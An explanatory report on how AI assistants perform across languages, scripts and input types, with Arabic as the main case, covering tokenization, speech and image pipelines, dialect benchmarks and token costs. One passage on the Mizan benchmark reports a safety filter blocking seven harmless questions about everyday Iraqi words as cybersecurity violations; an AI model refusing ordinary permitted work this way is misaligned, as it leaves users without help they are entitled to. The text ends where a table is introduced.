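# Performance gaps in AI assistants across languages, scripts and input types, with Arabic as the main case

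## What does an AI assistant do with text, speech, images and files?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Each is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People type and talk to these assistants in many languages, and send them photographs and files. An assistant may answer a request correctly in English but wrongly in Arabic, or correctly when the user types it but wrongly when the user says it aloud.

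A performance gap is the difference in a system's score on the same task between two groups of users or inputs, such as English and Arabic speakers, or typed and spoken questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) uses the term "disparate performance" for one such gap, in which a voice model may work less well for people with some accents.

A script is a writing system, such as Latin or Arabic, and is distinct from the languages written in it. Persian and Urdu use the Arabic script but are not forms of Arabic, and Persian is written in Cyrillic letters in Tajikistan. A dialect is a variety of a language used in a particular region or community. A low-resource language has little digital text or recorded speech available for training.

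### Arabic and its varieties

*Fanar* (2025), a paper on an Arabic-centred AI system, reports more than 310 million Arabic speakers in the Middle East and North Africa. A broader count reaches 467 million people in 60 countries. Most speakers encounter two kinds of Arabic. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal language of news, schools and official documents across the Arab countries, but nobody grows up speaking it. Children learn a regional dialect at home, such as Egyptian or Iraqi, and *Large Language Models and Arabic Content* (2025) puts the number of significant dialects at about 30. Even for native speakers, writing MSA is therefore close to writing a second language, according to *ArabiGEE* (2026), a study of Arabic grammar errors, and they often mix in dialect unintentionally.

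The Arabic dialects have their own sounds, vocabulary and word forms, and some of their constructions do not exist in MSA. They also have no fixed spelling. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (Zaghouani, 2026), which looks back on twenty years of making Arabic language resources, argues against treating the dialects as accents or slang, as an English reader might. Many dialects have little written text, so the label "low-resource" fits them much better than it fits MSA, which has a lot.

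Arabic script runs from right to left, but numbers and Latin words inside it run from left to right. Hebrew, Persian and Urdu have the same mixture. *Towards the Right Direction in BiDirectional User Interfaces* (Goldenberg and Tractinsky, 2021) puts the number of people who speak such "bidirectional" languages at more than half a billion. Unlike Hebrew letters, Arabic letters join in print as well as in handwriting, and most change shape with their position. The letter meem, for instance, has one shape when it stands alone and three others for the beginning, middle and end of a joined group.

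Arabic has letters for long vowels and small marks above or below the letters for short ones. Writers normally leave these marks out, except in places such as children's books. *Arabic Script Resources* (2024), from the web standards body W3C, describes the same practice in Persian and Urdu. Readers supply the missing vowels from context. The three letters q-b-l can spell *qabla* ("before"), *qabila* ("he accepted") or *qabbala* ("he kissed"), and an Arabic reader seldom notices the ambiguity.

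Digits vary by region. Algeria and Morocco use the European digits 0 to 9, while Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Iraq use both these and the Arabic-Indic digits. Iran and Afghanistan use a third set, in which several digits differ from the Arabic-Indic ones. Computers encode each set as separate characters, so a search for a "5" in one set will miss a "5" in another unless the software treats them as equal.

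Many people also type Arabic in Latin letters, which is called Arabizi. The practice began when phones could not handle Arabic script properly, and it continued after they could. Writers use numerals for sounds that English and French lack, such as 3 for the letter ayn and 7 for a strong *h*. Arabizi has no standard spelling. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) lists *7abibi*, *7bbi*, *7abebe* and *7bibi* as spellings of the word for "my love", and cites an earlier count of 69 spellings of the phrase "God willing" in Algerian comments. Words that are spelled differently in Arabic script can also look the same in Latin letters. For example, *matar* can mean "airport" or "rain".

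One short question, "Does the pharmacy open before 10?", can therefore reach an assistant in quite different forms.

| Form | The question |
|---|---|
| MSA, European digits | هل تفتح الصيدلية قبل الساعة 10؟ |
| MSA, Arabic-Indic digits | هل تفتح الصيدلية قبل الساعة ١٠؟ |
| MSA with vowel marks | هَلْ تَفْتَحُ الصَّيْدَلِيَّةُ قَبْلَ السَّاعَةِ ١٠؟ |
| Egyptian Arabic | الصيدلية بتفتح قبل الساعة ١٠؟ |
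| Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters | el saydaleya betefta7 abl el sa3a 10? |

In the last row the 7 and the 3 are letters, and the 10 is a number.

### The typed question

Suppose the user types the first version. The keyboard sends the computer one character at a time, each represented by a number in Unicode, the international catalogue of the world's scripts. Each basic Arabic letter has a single number, however many shapes it takes on the page. Software produces the joined shapes only when it draws the text.

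The computer also keeps the characters in logical order, the order in which the user typed them and a reader would say them. W3C's *Arabic & Persian Layout Requirements* (2025) explains that software works out visual order, the order on the screen from left to right, only for display. The first letter of the question comes first in memory even though it appears at the far right of the line. A language model therefore receives typed Arabic in reading order, as it does English.

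Next, the characters become bytes, the units in which computers store and send data. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, an English letter, a European digit or a space takes one byte, and an Arabic letter takes two. The 31 characters of the Arabic question therefore take 55 bytes, while the 33 characters of its English translation take only 33.

A program called a tokenizer then groups the bytes into tokens, the units that the model reads. A token is often a word or part of a word, and it comes from a fixed list that has entries for common strings of characters. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these through many layers of calculation, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. It then converts the tokens back into characters, and the user's phone or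 browser puts the characters in visual order and joins the letters.

Text can pass through an assistant with very little loss. Encoding is reversible, and most current tokenizers can reproduce any text exactly, although they may split an Arabic word into more pieces than an English one. The model has to use context to work out the vowels the user left out, for example to decide whether q-b-l means "before" or "he kissed". Software that cleans up text before it reaches the model can damage it. Persian spelling, for example, uses an invisible character that keeps two neighbouring letters from joining, and the Unicode Consortium warns that removing it can change the meaning of a text or leave it meaningless. A correct answer that mixes Arabic with numbers or English names can also appear on screen in the wrong order.

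### The spoken question

Speech reaches the assistant as a recording, with no letters and no gaps between most of the words. The older way to process it is a cascade of models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how, in the first voice version of ChatGPT, one model turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. OpenAI adds that "information could be lost across models".

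The main loss happens at the first step, transcription. The language model receives only the transcript, so it misses the speaker's tone and hesitation, and any transcription mistake looks like something the user said. Dialect makes such mistakes more likely. Egyptians normally drop the *q* in *qabl* and say something like *abl*. A system that spells the word as it sounds will write a common Arabic spelling of the company name Apple, and the language model then has to recognize that a sentence about the pharmacy doesn't refer to the company. It may well do so, since these models are good at correcting small errors from context. A wrong number or drug name is harder to correct, because the false version often makes perfect sense.

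The alternative is a model that takes audio directly. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes how this works in a model that accepts text, images, audio and video. Software converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is at each pitch over time. A few layers of the network shorten the chart in time and turn it into a fixed number of tokens per second. Further layers process these audio tokens and merge neighbouring ones, and the language model receives the result in place of written words. The April 2025 version of Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API* gives a rate of 32 tokens per second, so a three-second question becomes 96 tokens in any language, because the number depends on the length of the recording rather than the spelling of the words.

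A model that processes audio directly can use information that a transcript leaves out. Google says Gemini can tell speakers apart and detect emotion in a recording. But compression can blur short sounds, and a model trained on few recordings of a dialect may misinterpret it without leaving a written trace of the error. A cascade produces a transcript that people can check, and OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this chained design for developers who want to inspect the text between stages.

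A voice assistant can now combine the two. GPT‑Live, which has run ChatGPT's voice mode since July 2026, listens and speaks by itself but passes questions that need a web search or longer reasoning to a separate model. This reintroduces a hand-over for harder questions, and OpenAI tells developers to check that it preserves the user's intention.

### The photographed question

A user might instead photograph a question on paper. The photograph is a grid of coloured dots, which many assistants pass to an image encoder, the part of the system that turns pictures into tokens. In *Youtu-Parsing-Omni*, the encoder cuts the image into small patches of equal size and makes each patch a token. It then relates the patches to one another, merges neighbours and sends the result to the language model. The system doesn't have to produce a list of letters at any point.

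Images can lose detail because the number of tokens per image is limited. A large page may have to be shrunk, and small marks disappear first. This is a bigger problem for Arabic than for English, because many Arabic letters share one basic stroke and differ only in their dots. The word *taftah*, "it opens", begins with a letter that has two dots above the line. With a single dot above, the word is *naftah*, "we open"; with two dots below, it is *yaftah*, "he opens". Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude* advises users to send images of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.

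The other route is optical character recognition (OCR). An OCR program turns the image of text into characters, and the assistant then handles the question like a typed one. The language model may never receive the image, so if the program misreads a dot or puts two columns in the wrong order, the model may have only the faulty text, much as in a speech cascade.

### The question in a PDF

A PDF file is a set of instructions for drawing pages. A PDF made with a word processor usually also has a text layer, which records the characters that the shapes on the page stand for. A PDF made with a scanner may contain only pictures of pages, even though the two files can look identical on screen.

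An assistant can read a PDF's text layer, look at an image of each page, or do both. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, Claude does both, because the system converts every page into an image and supplies the extracted text with it. On one cloud service that offers Claude, a three-page file takes about 7,000 tokens with images and about 1,000 with text alone. Anthropic states that Claude processes text and images in PDFs of up to 100 pages but only text in longer ones.

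An assistant that reads only a file's text misses its charts, layout and handwriting. It may get nothing from a scan unless an OCR program has already added a text layer. In Arabic files, the text layer can also be wrong. Some PDFs store the characters in visual order, so the words come out backwards. Others use old codes that give each joined shape of a letter its own number. W3C says that nobody should use these codes for general exchange of text, but old files still contain them. Using an image of the page avoids both problems, but the assistant may misread small dots, as it can in a photograph.

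### How to state a gap

Suppose an assistant answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly in English and 68 of the same 100 in Arabic. The performance gap is 12 percentage points. The same result can be reported as a 15% lower score in Arabic, because 68 is 85% of 80, or as 60% more wrong answers, because mistakes rise from 20 to 32. All three figures are correct, but the last sounds far more alarming, so it is safest to report the two scores themselves.

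If a tester types the English questions but plays recordings of Egyptian speakers for the Arabic ones, any difference in the results mixes the effects of language, dialect and speech. Typing the same questions in English, Modern Standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic, and then playing the Egyptian version aloud, would separate these effects.

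## How large is the gap between languages in typed text?

On multiple-choice exam questions, the strongest models now do almost as well in Arabic as in English. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists four Claude models' scores in 14 languages besides English, as percentages of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable of the four, reaches 99.6% in Arabic and 98.5% in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, reaches 96.6% in Arabic and 87.0% in Yoruba.

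Global-MMLU is an exam in 42 languages, based on an English test called Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU). MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing gets about 25% right. Global-MMLU is a parallel test, meaning it has the same questions in every language. A lower score in Arabic therefore can't come from harder questions being chosen, though it can come from a bad translation.

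Anthropic ran the models at their highest effort setting, which lets them reason at length before they answer. The gap may be larger in products that use a lower setting to save time or money. Anthropic also left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer, which make up at most 1.7% of the questions behind any score. That is about four times Fable 5.2's 0.4% shortfall in Arabic, so the exact size of such a small gap is uncertain.

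Reporting a score as a percentage of the English score can also make a gap look small. If Haiku 5.5 answers 90% of the English questions correctly, it gets 10 out of 100 wrong in English, 13 in Arabic and 22 in Yoruba.

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a technical report from September 2026, gives the model's average accuracy as 94.0% across 42 languages, including Igbo and Chichewa. Claude Opus 5 averages 92.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 averages 89.0%. An average over so many languages can hide a weak one, because scoring 40 points lower in a single language would reduce the average by less than one point.

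Models from more than one developer score high in Arabic. In Artificial Analysis' *Arabic Language*, an independent ranking that includes a shorter version of Global-MMLU, two models from early 2026 score above 90: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (93) and Claude Opus 4.6 (92). The ranking doesn't list English scores beside the Arabic ones, so it can't be used to measure the gap between the two languages.

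### How fast the exam gap shrank

The gaps were much wider in 2025, when Anthropic published an earlier version of its table. The figures below are again percentages of each model's English score.

| Language | Opus 4 (2025 table) | Fable 5.2 (2026 table) | Haiku 3.5 (2025 table) | Haiku 5.5 (2026 table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0 | 99.8 | 94.6 | 98.1 |
| Arabic | 96.9 | 99.6 | 84.7 | 96.6 |
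| Hindi | 96.7 | 99.4 | 80.1 | 96.6 |
| Bengali | 95.2 | 99.2 | 72.9 | 95.4 |
| Swahili | 89.5 | 99.2 | 64.7 | 94.0 |
| Yoruba | 78.9 | 98.5 | 46.1 | 87.0 |

The 2025 table used a different set of translations, made by professional translators for 14 languages, so a change of a point or two means little. The rise in Yoruba is far too large for the different translations to be the likely reason. In Arabic, the small 2026 model scores roughly as well as the large 2025 model.

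OpenAI had reported the same trend in its 2024 GPT-4o system card. On a set of school science questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 54 percentage points lower in Hausa, another Nigerian language, than in English. For GPT-4o, the gap was less than 20 points.

### Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

An exam can reveal a gap only if some of its questions are hard for the model. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses puzzles that can be made as hard as needed. In one, a merchant starts with a sum of money, and each deal multiplies the sum by one small number and adds another. The prompt lists the deals out of order, and the model has to work out the final sum. Most of the models were given between 100 and 600 deals.

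Two other puzzles involve walking through rooms, where each key leads to a specific room or, in the harder version, to one of two rooms with given probabilities. In the last two, the model must find the shortest chain of friends between two people or rank players from their match results. The researchers wrote the puzzles in English, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Tamil and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. For every puzzle, four models each answered 50 questions per language at each of 20 difficulty levels, for a total of 140,000 prompts.

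At the easiest levels, the models got nearly everything right in every language. At the hardest levels they failed in every language. The differences appeared in between, because accuracy usually fell sooner in the other languages than in English. To express this as one number, Jain and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the results in each language, with f(c) as the accuracy at complexity c. They then found the complexity c* at which a language's curve was furthest from the English one:

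gap = f_English(c*) − f_language(c*)

This is the largest difference at any level of difficulty, so it will normally be bigger than an average gap on an exam. The results for Arabic are below, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean English was ahead, and bold marks gaps that exceed the margin of error.

| Puzzle | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 31B | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
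| Merchant's deals | **9** | **61** | **21** | 9 |
| Rooms and keys | **30** | **14** | **13** | **12** |
| Rooms with probabilities | 6 | 4 | −6 | 7 |
| Chain of friends | 7 | −4 | −2 | −7 |
| Ranking of players | **30** | **27** | **14** | 3 |

Half of the 20 comparisons show a clear gap, always in favour of English. The other half show no clear gap, even though all the puzzles need long reasoning. Tamil and Telugu had the largest gaps overall. But GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 25 points higher in Chinese than in English on the chain of friends puzzle.

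Bad translation is an unlikely cause of the gap. For two of the Gemini models, the researchers translated puzzles from the worst-scoring languages back into English, and the scores did not differ significantly from those on the original English puzzles. A better reason for caution is that few users ask anything like a 300-step puzzle. The test also leaves out the largest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

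### Keeping track of a room

Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, found a wide gap between languages on a more familiar kind of task. They described 100 simulated homes in eight languages and asked models where things were. The description states the answers to the easiest questions. Harder ones are about what a person would see after turning round, or where an object is after several moves. In the last group, the model must write a map of the scene as structured data.

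Averaged over nine models, scores in Arabic were 24.7 points below those in English. Thai was 20 points below, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean together were 10 points below. GPT-4o scored 93.3% on the maps when it read the English descriptions and 55.1% with the Arabic ones. It scored 99.4% when it received the scene as structured data instead of prose, so it could evidently produce the map but had difficulty getting from the Arabic description to the right answer.

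Harder wording in the Arabic questions could explain a few points of GPT-4o's gap between English and Arabic, but probably not most of it. The researchers gave some of the tasks to at least three native speakers of each language. On questions about objects that had moved, English speakers scored 42.3% and Arabic speakers 37.6%, while GPT-4o scored 52.4% in English and 29.8% in Arabic. However, three or so people per language is a very small sample.

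The marking may also have contributed to the gap, because a program compared each answer with a list of accepted terms and may have rejected some correct answers in unexpected wording. Even on the easiest questions, which asked for a stated fact, the models averaged only 29.1% in Arabic, against 50.2% for English, Spanish and German together. Such a low score suggests that not all the errors were failures to understand. Most of the 13 models in the study were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the 24.7-point gap is a poor guide to the strongest current assistants.

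### English is not always the best language

The gap between a model's scores in English and another language shows how good the model is in that language only if the English score is good. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, compared models with native speakers instead. Their questions need no specialist knowledge. One scenario reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The answer is yes, but the reader has to keep track of who deceived whom.

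The researchers adapted an English set of such questions into 11 more languages. Forty native speakers of each language answered the questions, and three models each answered them 40 times per language.

| Language | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Arabic | 95% | 77% | 79% | 74% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
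| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

None of the three models scored highest in English. GPT-4o's Arabic score was only 5 points below its English score, but 17 below its Spanish score and 18 below the score of Arabic speakers. DeepSeek-V3's Arabic and English scores were within a point of each other because both were low. A developer who compared Arabic only with English would have missed most of the problem.

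These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Still, all three did worse on these simple questions in Japanese than in any of the other 11 languages, even though Japanese has a great deal of digital text and its Global-MMLU results are close to those for English.

### Dialectal Arabic

The Arabic in exams such as Global-MMLU is Modern Standard Arabic, so a score of 99.6% does not measure how well a model handles Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. For *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025), human translators put 3,135 questions from a corrected version of MMLU into five dialects, and native speakers reviewed the translations. For each variety, the table shows one answer option and the average score of 19 models small enough to run on modest hardware. Word overlap is the share of all distinct words in two versions combined that appear in both.

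| Variety | "Only for women" | Word overlap with MSA | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Only for women | – | 62.8% |
| MSA | فقط لدى النساء | – | 51.9% |
| Emirati | فقط عند النساء | 61% | 49.8% |
| Egyptian | بس عند الستات | 59% | 48.9% |
| Saudi | بس عند الحريم | 70% | 48.2% |
| Syrian | بس عند النسوان | 51% | 46.6% |
| Moroccan | غير عند العيالات | 41% | 45.0% |

These models scored 11 points lower in MSA than in English, and on average another 4 points lower in the dialects. The two dialects with the fewest words in common with MSA had the lowest scores. Jais 2, a much larger Arabic-centred model that Altakrori and colleagues added later, scored 76.2% in English, 70.7% in MSA and 67.2% in the dialects. Its total gap was smaller, but its drop from MSA to the dialects was almost the same.

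When the researchers named the dialect in the prompt, scores in the dialects on this exam fell by about 2 points. Training a model for a single dialect did not help much either. *Nile-Chat* (2025) introduced models for Egyptian Arabic in both Arabic and Latin letters, and the 12-billion-parameter version got 61.9% of the Egyptian questions right, compared with 61.5% for Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 of about the same size.

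An exam may understate the difficulty of dialect, though. The translators had instructions to keep formal terms where a speaker would naturally use them, so even the Moroccan version of a question about law or chemistry contains a lot of MSA, much more than a message to a friend or a complaint to a phone company.

For the strongest models, the best recent evidence comes from Iraq. In *Mizan*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), members of Iraq's national language-model team, wrote and reviewed new questions in Iraqi Arabic instead of translating foreign ones. Some questions test words that mislead readers of MSA, such as *hwaya*, which means "many" in Iraqi but resembles the MSA word for "hobby". They tested 27 systems and report that most scored 14 to 18 points lower in Iraqi than in MSA. Nine systems scored 100% in MSA, but none scored above 84.9% in Iraqi.

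But the Iraqi and MSA parts do not contain the same tasks. The MSA part has 40 multiple-choice questions. The Iraqi part has 100 multiple-choice questions and 50 simulated official letters, from which the model must extract details such as the sender, the date and the required action. No system scored above 56.4% on the letters, which lowers every system's Iraqi average.

Scores without the letters can be calculated from the published totals. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 84.4% across three equally weighted Iraqi tasks and 53.7% on the letters, so its average on the two multiple-choice tasks must be about (3 × 84.4 − 53.7) ÷ 2, or close to 100%. The same calculation gives at least 99% for the joint leaders, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap for these models almost disappears on comparable questions.

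Models still handle the letters poorly, mainly because they don't follow Iraqi office conventions. For example, they often copied the whole hierarchy in a letterhead when the correct answer was only the office that issued the letter. Without similar letters from another country, nobody can tell how much of the difficulty is specific to Iraq.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily also conclude that models marketed as Arabic specialists are really MSA specialists. Two of these, ALLaM-7B and SILMA-9B, scored about 10 points below the general-purpose Ministral 8B on the Iraqi part. But they also scored 10 points below it in MSA, so they may just be weaker models overall. The researchers ran both in a compressed form, which can lower accuracy.

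Claude Fable 5 scored only 77.3% in Iraqi because its safety filter blocked seven harmless questions about everyday words, such as *khosh* ("good"), as cybersecurity violations. It answered nearly all the other multiple-choice questions correctly. *Mizan* counts blocked questions as wrong, but Anthropic's multilingual table leaves them out, so the same fault would not lower a score there.

### Arabic in Latin letters

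A survey by Keleg and colleagues suggests that a weakness in Arabizi, Arabic typed in Latin letters, would affect some users more than others. Of 33 Egyptian respondents, 22 thought Arabizi was useful only in limited contexts, and ten Egyptians had given it up, but four Tunisians, two Lebanese and two Moroccans typed Arabic only in Arabizi. The researchers recruited people through social media and academic mailing lists, so the numbers are not national estimates. One respondent who lives abroad now uses ChatGPT to turn Latin letters into Arabic script and says it "sometimes gets it right".

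*How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?* (Mahdi, 2025) tested seven models on rewriting 100 Tunisian social media comments from Latin letters into Arabic script. The measure was the character error rate (CER), the number of wrong, missing and added characters divided by the number in the correct text. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate at 0.15, or about one error for every seven characters, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.19. Tunisian has no fixed spelling, so some of these errors may be acceptable variants. Qwen 3 had a rate of 3.16, which is possible only if it added a lot of extra text.

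The models also had to judge whether each comment was positive, negative or neutral. The best, GPT-4o mini, was right 60% of the time, while always answering "positive" would have scored 37%. Mahdi labelled all the comments himself, though people often disagree about the tone of a short comment. His results also do not separate the effect of Latin letters from that of Tunisian dialect.

*When Similar Means Different* (2026) isolates the effect of script by presenting the same Arabic and Hebrew words in their original scripts and in Latin letters. With Latin letters, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B at identifying related words in the two languages fell by 33 points. Some weaker models improved, including Aya 23 8B, which gained 16 points. This is a specialized task, so the drop may not be as large in ordinary chat.

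Other languages have more direct evidence. In *Script Gap* (2025), a study of health questions in Indian languages, the average penalty for Latin letters was 8.6%. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) compares Bangla dialects in Bangla script and in Latin letters, and Bangla script did better in all 19 combinations of model and method. A Gemini model scored 62.1 out of 100 for similarity to a reference text with Bangla script and 57.8 with Latin letters. Converting the Latin text back to Bangla script by fixed rules lowered the score to 55.6, because the conversion got many characters wrong. Putting a simple converter in front of an assistant may therefore not help Arabizi users either, especially as their spelling is less regular.

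Some models also reply in the wrong script. In *PingPong* (2026), several sometimes summarized Algerian Arabizi conversations in Arabic script. These summaries could be accurate but useless to someone who cannot read that script. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in its native script for the best results, but the person typing may not want to use it.

### Has the gap closed, or can exams no longer show it?

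The exam results are good evidence of real progress. Global-MMLU still works as a test, since it shows gaps between languages when a model is weak enough, as with Haiku 5.5's Yoruba score. High scores also extend beyond translated American questions. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 averages 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English.

When scores are near the top of the scale, however, exams can't show much difference between languages. Jain and colleagues point out that MMLU contains faulty questions and translations, so even a perfect model might not score 100%. A model can be near the highest possible score in two languages and still be weaker in one of them. Faulty translations can also make a model look weaker in a language than it is. On one mathematics test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did 1.2% worse in Telugu than in English, which Jain and colleagues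 say may be due to such errors. The last 0.4% in Arabic could have the same cause.

The harder tests show that a model with equal scores across languages on easy questions may still have unequal scores on long ones. Fable 5.2 and its closest rivals were not included in these tests, so it is unclear whether they have the same weakness. The puzzle, room and comprehension tests include no language from sub-Saharan Africa, so the encouraging result in Yoruba is based only on the exam.

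Nearly all of these tests also require a model to choose or extract an answer, and few judge how well it writes. Alseelawi and Aljumaily have 150 open-ended items that cover writing in Iraqi, translation and safety, but human judges have not finished marking them. The marking scheme penalizes fluent MSA with a few Iraqi words added, a fault that no multiple-choice exam can detect.

The strongest models should therefore be about as likely to answer a short factual question correctly in MSA as in English, but small models lose accuracy even on the exam. There is no comparable evidence for long tasks or messages in Arabizi.

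## Why does the same text take more tokens in some languages?

An assistant usually needs more tokens for Arabic than for the same text in English, even when it answers equally well in both. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, and a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once. The same request can cost more in Arabic, and a long Arabic document may not fit where its English translation would. The difference comes from how computers store letters as bytes and how a tokenizer learns to group those bytes.

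### From letters to bytes

A byte has 256 possible values, far too few for all the characters in Unicode, so UTF-8 uses one to four bytes per character. An English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two, and a Bengali or Thai letter three. The three letters of the word قبل (*qabl*, "before") become the six bytes 217, 130, 216, 168, 217 and 132.

Arabic writing leaves out short vowels, which offsets some of this. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared translations of about 2,000 sentences. The Arabic version had 12% fewer characters than the English one but took 60% more bytes. Shan, a language of Myanmar in which every consonant and vowel sign takes three bytes, needed almost four times as many bytes as English.

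### How a tokenizer learns its tokens

Most current tokenizers build their list of tokens with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with the 256 single bytes as tokens. It then counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a training text, adds the most frequent pair to the list as a new token, and replaces that pair with the new token throughout the text. It repeats these steps until the list reaches a chosen size.

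Suppose the training text has 13 words: "before" six times, "for" three times, "or" twice and قبل twice. The list has room for five new tokens. The most frequent pair, *o-r*, occurs 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 times across the three English words, so it becomes the first new token.

| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | "before" | قبل |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | b·e·f·o·r·e | 6 tokens |
| 1 | o + r | 11 | b·e·f·or·e | 6 tokens |
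| 2 | f + or | 9 | b·e·for·e | 6 tokens |
| 3 | b + e | 6 | be·for·e | 6 tokens |
| 4 | be + for | 6 | befor·e | 6 tokens |
| 5 | befor + e | 6 | before | 6 tokens |

(In steps 3 and 4 several pairs tie, and the program takes the one nearest the start of the word.)

The list is now full. "Before" is one token, but قبل is still six, because each pair of bytes in it occurs only twice. The tokenizer applies the same merges to any new text. "Force" becomes three tokens, *for·c·e*, even though the word never occurred in the training text. The Arabic word قلب ("heart") becomes six, one for each byte.

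A longer list or more Arabic in the training text would change the result. With five more places on the list, قبل would become a single token too. If the list stayed the same length but قبل occurred seven times instead of twice, it would take the last three places. It would then need three tokens, and "before" would need four. Real tokenizers have lists of 100,000 entries or more, but they still split words into small pieces for the same reason when the script is rare in the training text.

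*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured how the mix of languages in a tokenizer's training text affects token counts. Serval built tokenizers with 50,000 entries from equal amounts of European Parliament text, changing only the share of French. With no French in the training text, French sentences took about 1.8 times as many tokens as their English translations. With 25% French, they took 1.17 times as many. Raising the share to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. Including a fairly small share of a language in the training text can therefore remove most of the difference, at least when the tokenizer covers only two languages.

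Before merging, most tokenizers cut the text into words by a fixed rule, and no token can cross a cut. A rule that cuts words at vowel signs can greatly increase the number of tokens. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compares two Nepali–English tokenizers that differ only in whether the rule counts vowel signs as part of a word. The one that does uses 1.58 tokens per Nepali word, and the other uses 4.78. The paper also reports that 63% of the most-downloaded text-generation models use a rule that recognizes only letters.

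### Fertility and token ratio

Two measures describe the result:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

token ratio = tokens in one language ÷ tokens in the English translation

Fertility is useful for comparing tokenizers on the same language, but it can mislead across languages because a single word in one language may need several in another. The Arabic word الصيدلية means "the pharmacy". If a tokenizer splits it into three tokens and gives each of the two English words one token, Arabic fertility is three times English fertility. But the token ratio, which determines the difference in cost, is only 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5.

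### What a higher ratio costs

Suppose an English request takes 1,000 tokens and the token ratio for Arabic is 3. The same request in Arabic then takes 3,000 tokens and costs three times as much. An Arabic reply also costs three times as much as the same reply in English and takes about three times as long to produce, because the model generates one token at a time.

The ratio also affects how much text fits in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the conversation and any files. At a ratio of 3, a 128,000-token window holds Arabic text whose English equivalent would take about 42,700 tokens. If a 300-page English report just fills the window, only about 100 pages of its Arabic translation would fit.

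The table uses GPT-4o's May 2026 price of $2.50 per million input tokens, as reported in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026).

| Token ratio | Tokens per request | Input cost of 1,000 requests | Content that fits in the window, in English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $2.50 | 128,000 |
| 1.43 | 1,430 | $3.58 | 89,500 |
| 3 | 3,000 | $7.50 | 42,700 |
| 15 | 15,000 | $37.50 | 8,500 |

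The cost difference may be smaller in a real product, because developers often put long instructions in front of every request, and English instructions cost the same whatever language the user types. It can also be larger, because some companies charge more per token for long inputs. Google charges $2 per million tokens for inputs to Gemini 3.1 Pro of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated a long conversation in which each turn resends everything before it, with French taking 1.41 times as many tokens as English. The French version reached the higher price at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

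The choice of model can affect cost more than the language does. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) estimates the monthly cost of a customer service chatbot that handles 100,000 chats. On GPT-4o, it would cost about 57,000 rupees in English, 94,000 in Urdu and 284,000 in Odia, a language of eastern India. On Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, it would cost less than 6,000 rupees in any of the three. The estimates are based on list prices and don't account for the quality of the answers.

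### Ratios then and now

The gap was far larger with older tokenizers. Petrov and colleagues found that GPT-4's tokenizer used 3.04 times as many tokens for Arabic as for the same text in English, and 15.05 times as many for Shan. One Shan word for "you" took nine tokens, compared with one for the English word.

Bytes explain only part of the difference in token counts. Arabic needed 1.6 times as many bytes as English, and the remaining factor of 1.9 (3.04 ÷ 1.6) came from the merges, which shortened English more than Arabic. For Shan, bytes contributed a factor of 3.9 and the merges a factor of 3.8.

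In 2024, OpenAI introduced a tokenizer with GPT-4o that has about 200,000 entries, twice as many as GPT-4's. It reduced the ratio from 5.90 to 1.72 for Bengali and from 4.36 to 1.66 for Urdu, according to Arimbur and colleagues. But the ratio for Odia fell only to 5.01, from 12.48, and the ratio for Santali, an Indian language with its own script, rose from 12.76 to 13.72. OpenAI also uses this tokenizer for GPT-5.

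Serval measured tokenizers in use in September 2026 on 1,997 sentences of translated news. The table shows some of the token ratios.

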